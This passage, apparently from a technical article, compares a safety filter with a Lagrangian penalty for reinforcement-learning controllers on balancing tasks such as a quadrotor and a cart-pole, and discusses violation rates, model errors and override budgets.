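The filter had fewer violations than the penalty wherever the penalty had any, and it allowed longer intervals in all three tasks. Haroon and colleagues attribute the longer intervals to the override, which frees the agent from hedging against violations.

### Whether the comparison is fair

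The 59.35% figure is the percentage of steps in which the quadrotor tilted more than 9.6°. It is not a crash rate, since an episode ends in failure at 30°.

The quadrotor experiment also does not show how much danger a satisfied constraint allows, because the Lagrangian agent did not satisfy its constraint. Its limit for predicted violations was 1%, but its final policies had a rate of 65.65%. The penalty may have grown too slowly. At that violation rate, each update adds only about 0.0065 to the Lagrange multiplier λ. The filtered agent had a strong penalty as well as a filter. It received a fixed penalty of 100 for every override, and λ would need more than 15,000 such updates to reach that size.

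The designers also gave the filter far more help. It needs an accurate reading of the current state, a model of the dynamics near the balance point, and a working backup controller. In these tasks, the backup could already balance each system by itself, but only with frequent updates. The penalty also needs the prediction, but it has no backup controller.

The results also depend on the learning algorithm and come from only three seeds. Haroon and colleagues also used SAC to train a Lagrangian policy and a filtered policy on a harder, three-dimensional quadrotor task. The Lagrangian policy had no hard violations, and its average interval was slightly longer than the filtered policy's (about 0.31 seconds versus 0.30). This test used a single seed, but it shows that a soft penalty can work well on a balancing task.

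Haroon and colleagues describe the filter's zeros as true by construction, but their appendix proves only that, in a linear approximation of the dynamics, each use of the backup keeps a weighted measure of the total error from growing. One component, such as the tilt, can still grow for a while as others shrink. The filter's prediction also covers only the moment of the next update, so it could miss a larger tilt before then.

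Even so, the override acts on individual steps and still works when training has gone badly, an advantage that better tuning of λ can't provide.

### Why a filter needs a well-trained policy

A filter can approve a dangerous action if its model is wrong. Suppose the quadrotor's tilt is 5° and growing by 10° per second, and the model predicts an acceleration of 20° per second squared. Over 0.3 seconds the predicted tilt is 5 + 3 + 0.9 = 8.9°, so the filter accepts the action. If the real acceleration is twice as large, the tilt reaches 9.8°.

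Moderate errors in the model did little harm in the tests. When the cart-pole's mass was 30% lower than in the model, the filter intervened on 13.91% of steps and the average interval fell by 37%, but the system stayed stable. Training with masses varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance, so randomised training and a filter can complement each other.

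Even with a correct model, a filter fails if it reacts when no safe action is left. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, but a filter that looks 0.3 seconds ahead covers only about 0.6 metres. The filter has to look further ahead, or the policy has to avoid approaching obstacles at that speed. The fallback actions in the motorway experiments had the same weakness.

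The backup controller for the three-dimensional quadrotor is unstable at the shortest interval the system allows, so an override could have made matters worse. The policy never triggered an override in the tests, including those with the mass changed by 30%, so its safety there came from training.

If the policy is poor, the filter can end up choosing most of the actions. When Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.4 seconds and let the agent choose only the control input, the filter overrode the agent at 80.6% of steps. The policy's proposals also limited the diabetes filter.

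These failures are a reason to keep the penalty and apply it to the filter's overrides. A designer could assign each override a cost of 1 and let λ rise until overrides stay within a set limit. The agent would learn to avoid situations that require an override, and the filter would handle the remaining cases.

Such a budget would still have to be small. If the filter overrides 2% of steps and 1% of its overrides fail, a 1,000-step episode has 0.2 failures on average, or one every five episodes. That calculation leaves out unsafe actions that the filter never flags. These are most likely if the designer uses the same faulty model to train the policy and build the filter, because the policy then learns to take the actions that the filter wrongly accepts.
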